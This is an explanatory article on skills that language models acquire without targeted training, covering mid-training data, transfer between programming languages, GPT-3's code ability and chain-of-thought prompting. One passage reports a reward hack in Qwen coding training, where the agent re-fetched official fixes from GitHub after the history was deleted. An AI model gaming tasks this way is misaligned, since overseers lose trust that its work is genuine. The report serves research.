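# Skills that AI models were never explicitly trained for: shared representations, code models and what developers can foresee

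## What it means for a skill to be untrained, and for it to be foreseeable

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, including computer code, by adjusting its internal numbers (its parameters) until it predicts well which token, a word or piece of a word, comes next. Models trained this way can answer questions, translate, write programs and find faults in them. Developers taught some of these skills deliberately, but others emerged without anyone choosing them. A few of those, above all the ability to break into computer systems, matter to people who never use the models.

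A capability is a kind of task that a model can do at a stated level of success under stated conditions. A skill is targeted if developers chose training data, tasks or rewards for it, and untargeted if it improved without such choices. Applying this distinction to a real model requires some knowledge of how developers build models, because they make choices at several stages, and those choices are not always named after the skills they produce.

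### How developers make a code-writing model

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict text and code, most of it from the public internet. Developers select and filter the sources, but they mostly aim for breadth.

Mid-training continues the same kind of prediction on a smaller, selected mix of data. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA published their full mix in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*. Of 500 billion tokens, about 41% came from pull requests (proposed changes to a shared code base, with the discussion around them), 20% from whole code repositories and another 20% from the original pretraining data. A further 10% came from records of coding agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools, issuing a command, reading the output and trying again. Ordinary pretraining text contains almost no such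 records, but they accounted for most of the gain in a trial with 100 billion tokens. Mid-training raised the score on a standard test of repairing real software bugs by nearly four points with the agent records and by less than one point without them.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further on example questions paired with good answers. The last stage is usually reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. This method suits code well because a computer can run each attempt against tests.

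The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2026) describes all of these stages for one model. The team started from a general pretrained model and mid-trained it on trillions of tokens, with code in 370 programming languages. After fine-tuning, they trained separate specialist copies for web development, tool use, single coding questions and long software-engineering jobs, then merged the specialists' skills into one model. The reinforcement learning tasks went well beyond programming puzzles and included writing secure code and repairing vulnerabilities, which are security flaws in software.

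The stages also depend on one another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recounts an experiment in which the same reinforcement learning recipe greatly improved the reasoning of a Qwen model but failed entirely on one of Meta's Llama models. It attributes the difference to mid-training data, which was rich in worked reasoning for Qwen but not for Llama. If that is right, it may be impossible to credit the skill to a single stage, since reinforcement learning rewarded better reasoning but the earlier data determined whether the model could learn it.

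### Four situations behind "not explicitly trained"

A developer who truthfully reports that nobody trained a model for some skill could be describing any of four situations.

The skill may be absent from the training data, or nearly so, as with programming in a new language. Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026), in *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, translated a set of hard programming problems into Gleam and MoonBit, two languages that became generally available in 2024, and gave them to four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. The models solved 0 to 1% of the problems in these languages, compared with roughly 59 to 89% of the same problems in Python and Java. Even for these models, which are now old, "absent" is slightly too strong, because GitHub already held 560 Gleam repositories before March 2024.

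A skill may also come from incidental data, meaning training data that teaches the skill although nobody included it for that purpose. The 12.1 million pull requests that NVIDIA's team gathered to teach software engineering almost certainly include many repairs of security flaws, because programmers repair security flaws in public. The best-measured case is translation. Google's PaLM, a model from 2022, could translate although nobody had deliberately given it translation examples. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (2023), Briakou, Cherry and Foster found more than 30 million translated sentence pairs, in at least 44 languages, in PaLM's training data. They then trained small versions of PaLM with and without those pairs. For translation into English from widely used languages, removing the pairs lowered the score of a one-billion-parameter model by 7.4 points of BLEU, a 100-point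 measure of overlap with human translations. At eight billion parameters, the drop was roughly two or three points. *Just Go Parallel* (2025) reports that a model given translated text only at the start of its training completely lost the ability to translate after that text ran out.

In other cases developers targeted a closely related skill. Repairing a vulnerability and writing an exploit for it (a working way to take advantage of the flaw) both begin with noticing the flaw and understanding what it permits. The Qwen Team rewarded repair. If their model also became better at attack, that gain would count as untargeted but would hardly be surprising. The best-known candidate for such a gain is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) calls the model "strikingly capable at computer security tasks",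 and *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic trained it in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour but not in security.

Finally, developers may have targeted the skill itself under another name. In *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, Pi, Lam and colleagues (2026) set out to make models better at working through typed commands. Their training-task generator covers nine domains, including security, and its list of component skills includes vulnerability analysis. The task generator in *CLI-Universe* (2026), also for terminal work, includes penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and exercises modelled on capture-the-flag contests, in which players attack a deliberately weak system to retrieve a hidden string. A developer who used such tasks could accurately describe the work as terminal training, but it would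 be a mistake to call the resulting security skill untrained.

Outsiders can seldom tell which situation they are looking at, because the leading developers do not publish their training data. Researchers have to estimate what it contains from public sources. In *EsoLang-Bench* (2026), a test in deliberately odd programming languages, Sharma and Chopra argued that the languages were unfamiliar to models because GitHub has between 340 and 60,000 times fewer repositories in them than in Python. These counts are decent evidence that the languages are rare in training data, but they cannot rule out that models saw some examples, or show what a developer may have added privately.

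### Shared representations, and the rival explanation

Transfer is a change in performance on one task caused by training on another, and it can be positive, zero or negative. After specialised coding training, the Qwen Team's model scored 83.1% on the 2025 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, while the general model with the same pretrained base scored 69.6%. The team concluded that reasoning learned on code carries over to mathematics, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of code, because the mid-training mix also included web pages selected for mathematics. Practice with one agent framework, the software that passes a model's commands to a computer and returns the results, helped only a little with other frameworks.

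The usual explanation for transfer involves representations, the patterns of internal activity by which a model encodes its inputs. For example, researchers trained OthelloGPT, a small model, only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. They found activity inside it that tracked the state of the board, although no training example had shown a board. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) discusses the case with two reservations: later work described the supposed representation of the board as a large collection of separate rules of thumb, and there was only weak evidence that the model used it to predict moves.

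A shared representation is one that a model uses for several tasks, languages or kinds of input. The hypothesis under test is that training on one task improves another because the model uses the same representations for both. The main alternative is that the model learned the second task directly from examples in its training data.

A coding agent uses a tool by writing the tool's name and some inputs, then receiving a result. A function call in an ordinary program has the same structure. In a small experiment reported in *Function-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle as Mid-Training for Coding Agent Foundation Models* (2026), researchers removed whole functions from Python programs and trained models to fill the gaps. The training text at this stage contained no tool use, but the models recovered skill at calling tools. The researchers took this as direct evidence that the two kinds of call share a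 structure. The result fits the hypothesis, but the scores measure only behaviour. They cannot show whether one representation serves both kinds of call or whether the Python exercise revived something the models had learned in earlier training.

Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position: Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, give the fullest statement of the rival view. They say "not explicitly trained" can mean either that the model never saw data for the skill, or that the data was there and the developers did not know. In the second case, they say, developers who train a language model are finding out what is on the web, at great expense. To prove the first, researchers would have to show that nothing in the training data could have been the basis for the model's output. Nobody can do this for a commercial model with secret data. Rogers and Luccioni doubt that anyone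 can do it for open models either, because researchers have no method for working out how much text, and of what sort, is enough to produce a given output. They conclude that there is no evidence that models learn skills without having seen data for them.

This is a strong argument about the burden of proof, but it does less to show that the data explain any particular skill, since a corpus that nobody can search can't support either the rival explanation or the hypothesis. Experiments that remove data are better evidence, and the PaLM experiment gives some support to both explanations, which can each be partly true of the same skill. When the translated sentences were removed, the small model lost much of its translation ability, as the rival explanation predicts. The larger model lost much less, and whatever ability it kept might rest on representations that several languages share. But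 the search for translated pairs worked on whole sentences and missed anything shorter, so the remaining ability might also come from shorter translations left in the data.

### Three senses of "emergence"

Many writers call untargeted skills emergent, a word that has caused a good deal of confusion. Krakauer and colleagues, who approach the subject from the science of complex systems, find three kinds of claim behind it:

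1. A specific ability improves sharply as models or their training data grow, though other researchers dispute how sudden these jumps really are.
2. A model has a capability that nobody specifically trained.
3. A model that only ever learned to predict tokens forms an internal "world model", as OthelloGPT appeared to.

A skill can be untrained and still foreseeable. Hacking ability, for example, could improve smoothly from each model to the next even if no developer aimed for it.

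Krakauer and colleagues are sceptical of all three, and their doubts about the first two concern the idea of surprise. Calling a capability surprising assumes that it is new and general, that it doesn't depend on memorised examples or shortcuts, that simpler models lack it, and that nobody could have expected it given the data and the size of the model. They judge that nobody has conclusively verified any of these assumptions. Human language may already contain a fairly complete description of the world, or may work on a network much like a programming language. A model's ability to extract information is less remarkable when the text already contains much of it, and a reader who cannot inspect the text cannot tell how surprised to be. Krakauer and colleagues would reserve the word "emergence" for cases where researchers can identify a new and simpler internal description that predicts what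 the model does, as bulk quantities such as mass and pressure describe a fluid without following each molecule.

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) defends the word "emergent" because single artificial neurons have none of the abilities of the whole network. That may be a reasonable use of the word, but it applies to every skill a network has, including those its developers worked hardest to train, so it doesn't help identify which skills anyone could have expected.

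### Kind, level and timing

A capability is foreseeable if a careful developer could have expected it. What the law requires a developer to expect is a separate question. It helps to ask separately whether the kind of capability, its level and its timing were foreseeable, because the answers often differ. For example, Britain's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, described the model as a step up in a field where performance was already improving rapidly, and noted that it had tracked such skills since 2023. Anyone following that work could have expected a new model to have hacking skills. It was harder to predict how skilled the model would be, or that it would have those skills in April 2026.

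It is difficult to predict how good a model will be at a skill, even one its developers target. The best-known forecasting tools, scaling laws, relate a model's size, data and computation to its accuracy at predicting tokens. Kearns (2025) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the original laws concern text similar to the training data, and that predicting such text accurately is different from having a capability like doing mathematics. Singhal and colleagues ran into this problem when they hoped that measurements that took little compute, made on the mid-trained model, would show which data mix would yield the best coding agent. The measurements improved with mid-training but did not track the final results closely enough to guide decisions, so the team gave every candidate the same fine-tuning and tested the resulting models.

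Rogers and Luccioni point out that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's results from models that used a thousandth of the computation, whereas researchers could not extrapolate results on a broad collection of other tests even from models half the size. They note that OpenAI knew in advance which test it wanted to predict and had optimised for predictability. To forecast how well a model will perform a skill, developers must first think to include that skill in the forecast, and they are most likely to omit skills they weren't targeting. Forecasting when a skill will reach some threshold is harder still, because it also requires guessing how quickly developers will build larger models.

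Whether a kind of capability is foreseeable can depend on how it is described. The Qwen Team used reinforcement learning to train an agent to repair bugs in real software projects. Earlier work had shown that agents sometimes cheat at such tasks by looking up the official repair in the project's stored history, so the team deleted that history. As the agent improved, it began reconnecting the project to GitHub, or downloading a fresh copy, and taking the answer from there. The team knew of no earlier report of this behaviour. It was predictable before training that the agent would look for the answer, but people discovered this particular method only when they examined what the agent had done. The team then wrote a rule to block it.

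Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2025) argue in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* that this is the normal order of events, and that such behaviours are "more often discovered than engineered". Discovering skills after training can be difficult because the results depend on elicitation, the prompts, tools and extra training that testers use to bring out what a model can do. Briakou and colleagues raised PaLM's score for translation out of English by 14 points on a 100-point scale by writing the names of the languages in those languages ("Français" for "French"). Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) found larger differences in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 79 of 80 problems in Brainfuck, a language with only eight symbols, by writing Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code. When the researchers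 forbade that method, it solved 29. Anthropic's weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6, with its parameters unchanged throughout, solved 12 problems without help, 12 when given a written description of the successful strategy, and 64 when given a small library of helper code that contained no solutions.

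## GPT-3: simple programs and step-by-step reasoning that nobody set out to train

In May 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its kind. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested whether it could pick up a task from an instruction and perhaps some examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. Their nine groups of tests included translation, general knowledge and reading comprehension, but none covered programming.

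Researchers at OpenAI also found that GPT-3 could write simple Python programs from docstrings, the short plain-English descriptions that programmers put at the top of a function. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, called the ability rudimentary but exciting because "GPT-3 was not explicitly trained for code generation".

OpenAI had seen something similar with GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor. The company had filtered GPT-2's training data to keep only English, but about ten megabytes of French remained, and the model could still translate a little between French and English.

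### The code in GPT-3's training data

About 60% of GPT-3's training examples came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, after OpenAI filtered it for quality. Another 22% came from pages that OpenAI collected by following links, and the rest came from books and English Wikipedia. None of these sources was a collection of source code. But programmers publish code on ordinary web pages, such as tutorials and question-and-answer sites, and a filter for good English prose would not remove all of it.

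OpenAI gave no figure for how much code remained. The nearest measurement comes from Google. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) studied models trained on web documents, dialogue and Wikipedia, again without source files as such. Pages that mixed code with text supplied 18.7 billion of the 2.81 trillion tokens in the training data, or about 0.7%. At the same share, about two billion of GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens would have come from such pages. This estimate is rough because the two companies filtered the web differently and Google's team had somewhat oversampled pages with code. Still, it suggests that GPT-3 learned to program from incidental code, which was a tiny fraction of its training data but far more than any person reads.

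In 2020, people had good reason to guess that GPT-3 could continue a piece of code. OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) had listed code autocompletion among the uses of GPT-2, giving the example of Deep TabNine, a tool trained on about two million files of code from GitHub. The GPT-3 paper also mentions code completion as a likely benefit of language models. But Deep TabNine was deliberately trained on code, so it showed that this type of model could learn to write code, not how much a model would learn from web pages alone.

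### HumanEval and a score of zero

To measure the skill, Chen and colleagues wrote a test called HumanEval. Each of its 164 problems gives a function's name, inputs and docstring, and the model has to write the rest. One of the easier problems is to add one to every number in a list. The researchers wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already held solutions to many published ones. Each problem has an average of 7.7 unit tests, which are small automatic checks of a program's output, and a program counts as correct only if it passes all of them.

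A language model chooses its tokens partly at random, so it may fail a problem on one attempt and solve it on the next. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. To estimate it, the researchers generated n attempts at each problem (they used 200), counted the number c that passed, and calculated

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

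The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain only failures, and the symbol in front denotes the average over the problems. Suppose a model makes five attempts at one problem and two pass. Then pass@1 is 1 − 3/5, or 0.4. For pass@2, three of the ten possible pairs of attempts contain only failures, which gives 1 − 3/10, or 0.7. Chen and colleagues showed that estimating pass@k by treating the pass@1 estimate as the chance of success on every attempt is biased. In this example, that method gives 1 − 0.6², or 0.64, for pass@2.

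They then trained GPT models of up to 12 billion parameters specifically for programming, using another 100 billion tokens of Python from 54 million public GitHub repositories. Descendants of these models, called Codex, powered the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. For comparison, they also tested GPT-Neo and GPT-J, two openly available models trained on a broad mix of text that was 8% GitHub code.

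| Model | Parameters | Code in its training data | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 12 billion | only what its web pages contained | 0% | not given |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 8% from GitHub | 6.4% | 21.4% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 8% from GitHub | 11.4% | 27.7% |
| Codex, smallest | 12 million | 100 billion tokens of Python | 2.0% | 8.6% |
| Codex, largest | 12 billion | 100 billion tokens of Python | 28.8% | 72.3% |

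The zero is odd, given that the same company had seen GPT-3 write working programs. Model size may explain part of it. The paper's summary gives the zero as GPT-3's score, but the plotted result is for a 12-billion-parameter model of the same family, and the full GPT-3 is nearly fifteen times larger. The test was also strict, giving no credit for a correct line or two, or for a function that handled most inputs but not all. The people who first tried GPT-3 on Python, by contrast, were free to choose what to ask it.

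GPT-3's score of zero is still informative, though, because smaller models did better. The smallest Codex model, with a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, solved 2% of the problems, and GPT-J, at half GPT-3's size, solved 11.4%. On this test, the amount of code in the training data mattered far more than the size of the model.

Conditions mattered in the Google experiment too. Austin and colleagues' largest model, with 137 billion parameters, solved 59.6% of a set of basic Python problems, although pages with code made up less than 1% of its training data. The task was easier because the problems were simple and literally worded, the prompt included several solved examples and three tests the new program had to pass, and a problem counted as solved if any of 80 attempts worked. Further training on just 374 problems added about ten percentage points at most model sizes. That is far too few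 problems to teach a model Python, so the extra training probably brought out an ability the model already had. The skill was also patchy, as even the largest models usually could not predict a given program's output.

The score of zero on HumanEval showed that a model related to GPT-3 could not write whole functions of a certain difficulty from a docstring without examples, which does not mean that GPT-3 could not program. A test with easier problems would have been more informative. *CodeEval* (2026), a more recent set, labels every problem as beginner, intermediate or advanced, so developers can see where a model starts to fail. OpenAI had a programming product in 2021, but if it had run HumanEval a year earlier and looked only at the total score, it might have recorded that its models had no programming skill.

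Codex also gave an early, discouraging result on transfer. Docstrings are written in English, so Chen and colleagues expected that starting from a model in GPT-3's family, which already represented English well, would produce better code than starting from an untrained network. The pretrained models learned faster but ended up no better, perhaps, the researchers thought, because there was so much code to learn from. This is some evidence against English and Python sharing much that is useful, but weak evidence about cases where code is scarce, as it was in GPT-3's own training.

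Once OpenAI was training models to write Python and had a test for it, how well they did it became much easier to predict. Their error at predicting Python fell smoothly as they grew, by about 9% for each doubling in size, and their pass rates on the test, HumanEval, rose smoothly. In 2021, OpenAI also judged that Codex did not materially lower the barrier to writing malware, but it expected more powerful models to bring advances and called for continued study. It had identified the kind of risk, but nobody could have predicted from these curves when a model would become dangerous.

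### InstructGPT: following instructions nobody had demonstrated

GPT-3 was awkward to use because it often responded to a request with more requests of the same sort. It had learned to continue documents, and some documents are lists of requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI tried to fix this. About 40 contractors wrote good answers for a training set of some 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked the model's answers to other prompts. OpenAI trained a second model to predict these rankings and used its predictions as the score in reinforcement learning. Contractors preferred the answers of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of GPT-3 85% of the time.

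More than 96% of InstructGPT's training prompts were in English and very few involved code, but it began to follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code. Given a French prompt to write a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 replied with three more ideas for stories, while InstructGPT wrote the story. When the prompt was a short Python function and a question about the purpose of one of its lists, GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options, while InstructGPT gave an explanation that was nearly right.

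Ouyang and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had generalised the notion of following instructions. That seems plausible, but the evidence is thin. They chose the prompts to illustrate the behaviour and did not measure how common it was. InstructGPT often answered in English when the instruction was in another language. GPT-3 could also do these tasks if the user worded the prompt carefully, and it answered the Python question about half the time without any rewording. So it was mainly the tendency to follow instructions that carried over from English prose, since the model had already learned French and Python in pretraining.

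The same training also made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 at translating French into English and at some reading-comprehension tests. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning reduced these declines, but InstructGPT still translated worse than GPT-3. Training on English instructions had made the model more likely to write in French but slightly worse at translating it, which suggests that "French" isn't a single skill that either transfers or doesn't.

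### "Let's think step by step"

In 2020, Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on arithmetic and found that it could do sums with three-digit numbers. But large models remained poor at problems that took several steps, and making them larger helped surprisingly little.

Researchers already knew that a model could do better if it wrote out its working, and several groups had trained models to do so. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes one such method, called scratchpads, which focused particularly on programs, where a model is more likely to reach the right output if it writes down each intermediate result. The largest models turned out to be able to write out their working without this training, although it had seemed like a skill that developers would have to teach.

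Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, changed only the prompt. Prompts usually contained some questions with their answers, followed by a new question. Wei and colleagues wrote eight examples that included a few sentences of working ("Roger started with 5 balls") before the answer, and the models then wrote out their working too. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this raised the score of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM from 18% to about 57%.

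The gains appeared only in models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and scored worse than when they answered directly. Wei and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning itself caused the gains. Scores did not improve when the prompt led the model to print a row of dots before the answer, which gave it the same amount of extra computation, or when the model wrote the steps after the answer. The model evidently had to write the steps first and use them to reach the answer.

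A few months later, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) showed that models could reason step by step without the examples. The researchers put the words "Let's think step by step" at the start of the model's answer, let it write its working, and then prompted it again for the final result. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems that take more than one step, this raised the score of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 model from 17.7% to 78.7%. Eight examples without working raised it only to 33.8%, while eight with working raised it to 93%.

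The wording mattered, as these results on MultiArith show:

| Words at the start of the answer | Score |
|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step." | 78.7% |
| "First," | 77.3% |
| "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." | 72.2% |
| "Let's think" | 57.5% |
| "Don't think. Just feel." | 18.8% |
| "Abrakadabra!" | 15.5% |

Some of the gains that Kojima and colleagues reported on other tasks came partly from format. On a task about whether a coin ends up heads or tails, the score rose from 12.8% to 91.4%, but a better-worded request for a direct answer was enough to raise it to 53.8%, about what guessing would give. On MultiArith, the same rewording raised the starting score only from 17.7% to 22.7%, so format explains little of the method's gain there. The method did not help with commonsense questions.

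These results also fit the view that models learn such skills directly from examples. The web contains many worked solutions, and an answer that opens with "First," looks like the beginning of one. Kojima and colleagues thought simple memorisation unlikely because the gains appeared in several models and on tasks as different as arithmetic and tracking objects that people swap. That is a fair argument against the recall of particular answers, but the models could still have learned the general form of a worked solution from many examples.

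Kojima and colleagues treated text-davinci-002 as a version of InstructGPT, and cited the published details of InstructGPT's data as confirmation that OpenAI had not specially engineered it for multi-step reasoning. Wei and colleagues had made the same assumption, but hedged it with "presumably". Participants in a forum discussion, *openai lied about sft vs rlhf*, recall that outsiders commonly confused the two models until OpenAI published an index in October 2022. *GPT is something really wide*, an online guide to these models, reports that OpenAI described text-davinci-002 as fine-tuned from code-davinci-002, a Codex model. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists code-davinci-002 at 47% on HumanEval, well above the 28.8% of the original Codex. The most famous demonstration of untrained reasoning therefore used a model trained on a great deal of code, although the researchers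 who used it did not know this.

Training on code cannot be the whole explanation, because the original GPT-3 also improved with the same prompt, most of all at its largest size. Controlled experiments would be needed to show how much the code added. The result on the original GPT-3 matters more for foreseeability. Customers had been using that model since 2020 and its parameters had not changed, yet a short phrase brought out reasoning that OpenAI had missed in its pre-release tests, which called for immediate answers. In 2021, Reynolds and McDonell published the prompt about splitting a problem into steps, but they tried it on a simple arithmetic problem and did not measure its effect across tasks. The ability was there for about two years before anyone showed how large and general it was.

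### From accident to target

As of 2026, developers deliberately train models for both skills, in mid-training and again in reinforcement learning, and current models write out intermediate steps without needing a special phrase in the prompt. A new model's success at Python or word problems is therefore poor evidence about skills that developers didn't target. To see how far programming ability spreads without targeted training, researchers need tasks that developers neglected, and tasks in rarely used programming languages are the most convenient.

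## From one programming language to another: when skill carries over and when it does not

A programmer who learns a second language keeps most of what they know, because sorting a list works the same way in Python and Ruby and only the notation changes. If a model represents the method separately from the notation, training it in one language should make it better in others. This transfer would be useful because most public code is in a few languages. The Stack v2, the largest public collection of code for training models, holds about 200 gigabytes of Python but only about two of Julia or Fortran, according to *Agnostics* (Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues, 2025).

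### Fine-tuning in one language and testing in 41

The widest test comes from Baltaji, Pujar and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-lingual Transfer in Programming Languages*. They started from CodeT5, a model with 220 million parameters that had learned from eight programming languages, and fine-tuned 58 copies of it, each on one task in one language. They then tested every copy on the same task in as many as 41 languages, which gave 1,808 combinations. The mean scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

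| Task | Fine-tuned in the tested language | Fine-tuned in another language | Not fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise whether two programs do the same thing | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Repair a program with some tokens changed | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Tell whether a program compiles | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Name the techniques a program uses, such as sorting | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.01 |

Fine-tuning in another language beat no fine-tuning on every task, but the model without fine-tuning is a weak baseline. A score of 0.01 suggests that the original CodeT5 was not producing the kind of answer the task required, so some of the gain must have come from learning the task. The gap between the first two columns is more informative about the languages. It is only 0.04 for naming techniques, which depends on what a program does, but 0.23 for repair, which requires writing correct code in the tested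 language.

Baltaji and colleagues also trained a separate model to predict the best language to fine-tune on for a given target language. They gave it facts about each pair of languages, such as whether both check types before running and how many words they have in common. Across the four tasks, the most useful facts were the overlap in keywords (reserved words such as "while") and in the names programmers give variables and functions. A family tree of programming languages predicted less well. The best training language for recognising equivalent programs in COBOL, an old business language, was Haskell, which looks nothing like it. Of the six training languages common to all the tasks, C++ did worst and Kotlin did best, although CodeT5 had never seen Kotlin in pretraining.

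The importance of names complicates the case for shared representations. Programmers use words like "count" and "total" in every programming language, so a model could carry a skill from one language to another by relying on familiar words, without an abstract representation of the method. The prediction program found only correlations, which are consistent with both explanations.

*Beyond Language Boundaries* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a larger code model, StarCoderBase (15.5 billion parameters), on either Java or Python improved its results in Kotlin, Haskell, Swift and AppleScript. The training data consisted of programs paired with descriptions, so here too, part of what the model learned may have been the task itself.

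For a fifth task, writing functions, Baltaji and colleagues changed only the prompt. They showed Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, three solved examples in one language and asked for a function in another. Examples in a different language often gave worse results than no examples, as Wu, Wang and colleagues point out in *Parallel-SFT* (2026).

### Reinforcement learning that helped one language at a time

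Wu and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tested transfer during reinforcement learning, the stage where developers now do much of their work on coding skill. They started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which could already write code and follow instructions, and trained it on 6,617 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition website. Each problem has a description in English, along with inputs and the outputs a correct program must print, so it isn't tied to any programming language. The researchers told the model which language to use, ran its programs and rewarded those that passed.

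They did this separately for 11 languages and tested the models in Go, PHP and Ruby on 377 other problems. Training in the tested language steadily raised the score, while training in one of the other ten, on average, raised it little and sometimes lowered it. The researchers repeated the experiment starting from the base version of Llama, with their own fine-tuning in place of Meta's, and found the same pattern.

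This is a surprising failure, because the model had practised solving the same kind of problem and only had to write the solution differently. *Agnostics* contains a similar experiment on newer models, with results that help to explain it. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues used reinforcement learning on Codeforces problems to improve models in rarely used languages, then tested some of the trained models in languages they had not practised. These are the percentages of problems that Qwen 3 4B, a small model from Alibaba, solved on the first attempt:

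| Reinforcement learning in | Python | Lua | Julia | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 11.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Lua | 33.0 | 23.0 | 6.6 | 3.0 |
| Julia | 35.1 | 8.4 | 22.0 | 3.9 |
| R | 31.6 | 9.1 | 7.9 | 15.0 |

Each model improved greatly in its own language and got worse in the other two rare ones. These figures contradict Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues' conclusion that their training does not lower performance in other languages. When they repeated the Lua training, the Lua score varied by about three points, so some of the smaller drops may be chance. The fall from 10% to 3% in R is harder to attribute to chance, and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model also got worse in R. Negative transfer therefore does happen, but it is far from universal. Other model families mostly held steady, and DeepSeek Coder, an older model from another Chinese company, rose from 4.8% to 8.6% in Julia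 after training in Lua.

The errors that training removed suggest why so little carried over. The researchers used a second model to classify the errors in programs that Qwen 3 4B wrote in OCaml, which is also a rare language. After training, the share of programs with syntax errors fell from 55% to 35%, and the share that misused built-in functions fell from 60% to 32%. Logic errors became slightly more common, perhaps because the simpler errors no longer hid them. The model had mainly learned to write OCaml properly, which doesn't help it write Julia. Reinforcement learning presumably teaches a model more about solving problems when it already writes the language well, so this explanation may not cover all of Wu and colleagues' results.

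Ordinary fine-tuning can do similar damage. Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on Python. The share of Python problems it solved within three attempts rose from 36% to 42%, while its Go score fell from 48% to 34% and its Java score rose slightly. When they updated only the parts of the network that contained neurons specialised for Python, the Python score rose further, to 46%, and the Go score fell less, to 38%.

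### Why prose might be different

Models that learn a task in one human language often perform it well in another. Wu and colleagues attribute this to matched texts, which express the same meaning in two languages and so help a model represent them alike. They cite Google researchers, who found translated sentences in 0.34% of PaLM's training data. Even without translations, people write about the same world and many of the same subjects in every language.

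Code offers less of this. A source file is nearly always in one language, and programmers use different languages for different jobs. A Python script for training a language model rarely has a counterpart in Ruby. The vocabularies also match less closely, since some languages have no words for classes, and a Java programmer may have to declare a variable as true-or-false where a Python programmer only assigns it a value.

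This explanation is plausible, but the web does contain some matched programs. CodeNet, one of the collections that Baltaji and colleagues used, has about 14 million programs in 55 languages, submitted to websites where many people solve the same problems. These programs are usually in separate files and cover only contest-style problems. If scarcity is the obstacle, adding matched programs should improve transfer, which Wu and colleagues could test directly.

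### Training on matched programs

They took 3,111 programming problems with Python solutions, leaving out any from Codeforces, and had a larger Meta model translate the solutions into other languages. They ran every translation and discarded those that failed the tests. Then they fine-tuned three versions of the Llama-3.1-8B base model on the same general instruction data plus 142,000 of these solutions, arranged differently:

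- In the single-language version, every solution was in the language that the later reinforcement learning would use.
- In the matched version, every problem appeared with solutions in all eight of the chosen languages.
- In the unmatched version, the solutions also covered eight languages equally, but each problem appeared in only one of them.

The researchers call the matched version Parallel-SFT, where SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning. They then trained each model with reinforcement learning in either Python or C++ and tested it in Go, PHP and Ruby, none of which had appeared in the fine-tuning code.

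Without the unmatched version, any advantage of the matched version over the single-language one could have come simply from seeing more languages. When the reinforcement learning was in C++, the unmatched model transferred better than the single-language model, so variety did matter, but the matched model transferred better still. All three versions used the same problems and the same number of solutions, so the comparison isolates the effect of matching fairly well. However, the matched version covered all 3,111 problems in every language, while the unmatched version covered only about 390 problems per language and solved each many more times. Some of the benefit could therefore come from practising each language on a wider range of problems.

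Wu and colleagues tested two tasks. The first was writing programs for Codeforces problems. The matched model transferred best throughout reinforcement learning, whether the researchers counted success on the first attempt or within eight. After practice in Python, it even outperformed models whose code training had all been in the tested language, when the test was in one of the other languages in the fine-tuning mix. The researchers suspect that a model learns more effectively in a language it already knows well. Matching did not measurably reduce performance in Python. After 500 steps of reinforcement learning in Python, the matched model solved 12.36% of the Python problems and the unmatched model 12.47%, a difference well within the margin of error.

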